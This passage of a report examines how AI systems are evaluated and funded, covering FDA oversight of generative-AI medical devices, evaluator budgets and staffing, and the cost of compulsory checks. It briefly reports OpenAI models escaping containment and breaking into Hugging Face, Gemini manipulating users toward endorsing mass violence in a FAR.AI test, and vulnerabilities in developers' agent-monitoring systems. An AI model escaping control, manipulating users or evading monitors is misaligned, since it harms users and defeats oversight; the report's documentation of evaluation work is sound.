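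On 18 August 2026, the FDA followed with a discussion paper on generative AI that also does not set policy. According to the summary in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own product. The FDA asks who should be responsible when the manufacturer does not control that model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists master files for underlying models among the discussion paper's topics. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that manufacturers can refer to in their applications without seeing it.

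In the paper, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This has some logic, because an examination cannot cover everything a general model might say to a patient. But early patients would bear more of the risk, and the arrangement is reasonable only if the monitoring would find serious faults quickly. The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

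### How much monitoring device documents describe

Little in the existing records suggests that monitoring would find faults quickly. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that only 9.0% of the FDA's documents on approved AI devices include a prospective study for surveillance after approval. This is the most frequently cited figure, and Konrad and colleagues cite the same result as 62 of 692 devices.

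The figure has become less precise in retelling. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* credits it to another publication and says that about 9% of devices had "plans" for surveillance, but the original figure counts devices whose public summaries mention a surveillance study. A hospital reading the summaries of the other 91% would find no such study, though some of those manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it there.

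Reports of harm are another possible source of warnings. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had at least one reported adverse event, and manufacturers recalled 5.8%. The low figures could mean that the devices are safe or that few people report problems. More devices were recalled than had reported adverse events, so some of the recalled devices had no reported event.

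*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* looked at the FDA's database of these reports and found that many entries were missing, vague or wrong. The format suits a device that breaks, such as a pump that stops. A doctor who sends home a patient with undetected sepsis may never learn that the software should have raised an alert, and a slow rise in such cases produces no single event to report.

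Hospitals often cannot check whether a device's inputs have changed, because they do not know what the original inputs were. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 approved devices, which found that 77.9% of the devices' summaries gave no demographic data about the patients in the tests. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 70 cannot tell from such a summary whether the manufacturer tested the device on anyone that old.

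## How much AI development invests in evaluation

A hospital that wants to test a diagnostic system on its own patients needs money, staff who can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and past cases that the developer has not used for training. It also needs access to the version it will run, time before the system goes live, and terms of service that allow testing. All of these count as investment in evaluation, and a shortage of one can waste the others. For example, an evaluator with $10 million can do little with it if they have only two days' access before a release.

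Four groups evaluate AI systems: developers test their own models, independent evaluators test them from outside, government institutes test them for the state, and organisations that use AI monitor the systems they use. Developers and organisations that use AI rarely publish what they spend on evaluation, so nearly all the available figures cover independent evaluators and governments.

### What the known budgets add up to

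METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, announced on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions totaled $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). METR's funding has grown, but the growth is hard to measure from these figures because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than its total recorded contributions that year.

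Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced a $40 million investment that valued the company at $400 million. Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, has also raised $40 million, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*.

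The American government's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

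| Organisation | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million | Donors' commitments over six months |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Venture capital |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | Venture capital |
| CAISSI (US) | $10–11 million | Annual public budget |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million | Annual public budget, inferred from the one-eighth ratio |

The five amounts total about $240 million. This total combines yearly budgets with money that may last several years, so it is not an annual figure. It also omits smaller evaluators and large consulting firms.

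Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). METR's commitments are about 0.01% of that, and all five amounts combined are about 0.03%.

### Why the ratio proves little

The four companies' spending pays for buildings and chips that also run ordinary cloud services. The evaluators' side of the comparison leaves out the developers' own testing, which is probably the largest part of evaluation, and evaluators' free use of the developers' models. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses significant free access to their models that it would otherwise have to pay for.

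A more basic problem is that testing costs do not depend on development costs. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 representative cases without an error indicate a failure rate below 0.1%, whether the developer spent a million dollars on training or a billion. If chip prices doubled, the ratio of evaluation to development spending would fall by up to half, though the tests would be no worse.

The cost of testing depends on how many tasks a system performs, how rare its failures must be and how often it changes. Suppose a developer wants a licence for 50 kinds of expert work, with 3,000 test cases for each. If a specialist marks 20 answers a day for $500 a day, marking all 150,000 would take 7,500 days and cost $3.75 million. If each of six updates a year required a full re-examination, marking would cost $22.5 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but an independent evaluator could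 not do it for many developers at once. METR's $71 million would cover one developer for about three years.

### Financial audits and drug trials

Very large listed companies generally pay their financial auditors less than 0.1% of revenue. At 0.05%, an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the two highest levels of AI audit would cost several million dollars a year, so even a demanding audit would be an ordinary business expense for such a company.

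In 2016, the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated that drug companies spent an average of $1,395 million for each new drug that reached the market, including the cost of failed drugs. About $965 million of this, or 69%, went to trials in humans. An AI developer that followed the same pattern would spend more than twice as much on testing as on everything before it.

The two benchmarks differ so much because a financial auditor samples records that a company already has, while a drug trial has to create its evidence by treating patients and waiting for results. Checking whether the tax company kept to its licence is like an audit, but finding out whether an antibiotic adviser improves patients' survival is like a drug trial, and a developer should expect it to cost far more than a benchmark run. Drug trials also help establish whether the product works at all, so a drug company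 would count as testing some of what an AI developer counts as development.

### Evaluators are short of people

Money may not be the main constraint on the best-known evaluators. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. Nine months later it had commitments for nearly five times that total, although it had also widened its plans.

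Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation lacked talent rather than money. Its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year. At that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that the shortages of talent and money are connected, because evaluators need donations to compete with the rapidly rising pay at AI companies.

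Requests for evaluators' time are growing faster than their staff. METR has six employees with access to Anthropic's internal systems, more than a tenth of the organisation. Six companies signed the White House Accord, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If METR sent six people to each, it would need 36, which is most of its staff, even counting those who do accounts and recruitment. When OpenAI needed an outside account of how its models had escaped containment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR supplied two employees and a contractor, according to CNBC.

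Higher pay can attract people from developers' own safety teams, but this mostly moves existing expertise. The move may still be worthwhile, since people can speak more freely outside the company. Training new evaluators takes years, and the field has few settled methods to teach them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results have more sources of variation when evaluators test a complete system instead of a model alone, and more again when they test several systems working together. Some new funding will therefore have to go into research on methods, and that research may not succeed.

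The shortage is probably less severe for the expert systems that most people use. Few people can investigate whether a model has a hidden objective, but many thousands of tax advisers and radiologists can tell whether an answer in their field is right. An examining body could soon hire some of them. It would still need people who know statistics and software, and auditing a general model requires expertise in many fields. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, described by Jefferson Public Radio, include privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among those fields.

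Small sums can also make a large difference. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a test by the nonprofit FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini refused a direct request to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance rate on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge is now giving FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests for the European Union's AI Office. Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting its grants as effective, but the example suggests that a few good researchers can achieve a lot if the developer responds.

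### Time, test cases and access

Outside organisations test some models before release. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

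Deeper reviews come later. Two METR projects, which tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, took three weeks each and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report appeared on 8 May, and its reviews of two parts of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Readers waited roughly two to three months for each review. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before either of the autumn reviews came out, so they could help readers judge the company's reasoning but came too late to affect that release.

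Developers could give evaluators more time by delaying the release or by giving them access earlier, while the model is still in training. A delay costs developers revenue and may help a competitor. Early access costs less, but the model may change after the evaluators have tested it. Developers could combine the two by starting evaluation early and repeating only the most important tests on the final version.

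Evaluators also have to keep buying new test cases, because old ones stop being informative. Krishnan says models now reach top scores on older benchmarks within months and that test questions leak into training data. Vals AI keeps its test sets private and develops them with institutions in each profession. The company benefits if buyers think public benchmarks are worthless, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same problems.

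Access also creates security costs for the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds details of an unreleased model is an attractive target, so it has to spend some of its budget on security before a developer can reasonably trust it with more access.

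Legal protection for testers is the cheapest investment, since a developer only has to change its terms of service. Most of the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study still do not clearly allow outside benchmarking. This uncertainty probably matters most to small evaluators, which cannot afford a lawsuit.

### A federal testing centre without a permanent head

Governments' budgets for testing AI are small compared with their planned spending on AI. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware, more than 20 times the AI Security Institute's implied annual budget, although the investment may be spread over several years. U.S. House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI received $10 million of that.

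The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million, adding only the $16 million meant for expansion, while NIST's figure appears to include another $1 million of general adjustments. The request would pay for 34 new posts in AI-related work but cut overall funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%.

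Other proposals go further. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. An authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, and the centre gets no money from it until Congress also appropriates the funds.

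Even $100 million would not solve all the centre's problems. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. But however much the centre spends, outsiders cannot use its reports to decide which systems to rely on if those reports stay secret.

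### Whether the market is filling the gap

Optimists can point to rapid recent growth. Vals AI has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, and says its revenue is already eight times that of 2025. Developers name Gray Swan as a security evaluator in 11 recent model reports. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". The new state laws on AI auditors may also add to demand.

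Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the network of evaluators is "not robust enough right now". The growth starts from a very low base, and most of it is funded by donors and investors who could lose interest. Compulsory audits would give evaluators a steadier income, but among the state laws, only Illinois's requires them, starting in 2028. If demand for audits rises before there are enough evaluators, companies may have to choose between waiting a long time and hiring auditors who do not know the subject.

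Market growth is also a poor guide to which systems get tested. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models. CAISI's planned expansion concentrates on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. The UK government said in a 2025 letter that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, leaving issues such as bias to other programmes in the same department. Of the $240 million in the table, only Vals AI's $40 million, about a sixth, goes to an organisation that mainly tests ordinary professional work. Some of Gray Swan's money will also go towards protecting AI systems that businesses already use.

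According to Hansard, the British MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute does not exist to prevent that kind of harm, so the example shows a gap in coverage more than a failure of its tests.

There are good reasons to spend heavily on evaluating frontier models. A catastrophe could harm far more people than bad tax advice, and a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it. The table also exaggerates the imbalance because it omits the FDA, professional bodies and companies like BSI, which assess particular products. But testing whether a model can help build a weapon does not show whether it would give the piano teacher correct advice about deducting her rent, so somebody has to pay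 to test that separately.

### When compulsory checks are worth their cost

Opponents argue that compulsory checks delay useful products and raise prices. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to impede the industry's growth, according to CNBC. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. The New York bias audits that used random scores are an extreme example. Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only for show.

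Whether a check is worth its cost depends partly on how many wrong answers it prevents or corrects. Suppose the tax company must check 200 random cases a week and pays two advisers a total of $200,000 a year to do it. If the error rate doubles, they notice after about 3.4 weeks, as in the earlier example, by which time the company has sent out 680 extra wrong answers. Assume that without the checks, nobody would notice until the next annual audit, on average 26 weeks after the doubling and 5,200 extra wrong answers later. The checks then prevent about 4,500 wrong answers. The advisers also correct about 8 ordinary errors a week, or about 400 a year.

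| Cases the company handles each week | How often the error rate doubles | Cost per wrong answer prevented or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Once a year | About $40 |
| 5,000 | Once in ten years | About $230 |
| 500 | Once a year | About $230 |
| 500 | Once in ten years | About $430 |

Only the first of these companies should do the checks if a typical error costs a client $100, but all four should if a typical error is a missed case of sepsis. This is an argument for setting requirements according to the harm an error can do, because a single rule for every expert system would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

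The table also shows why small companies have the most reason to resist. They need as many reviews as large ones to detect the same change, because an estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked, not the number handled. Ten small companies using the same system could share the 200 weekly reviews, which would bring the cost of each prevented error back to about $40 if the error rate doubled once a year. But they would first have to compare their cases, because a pooled figure could hide the one place where the system does not work. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed very differently from one hospital to the next.
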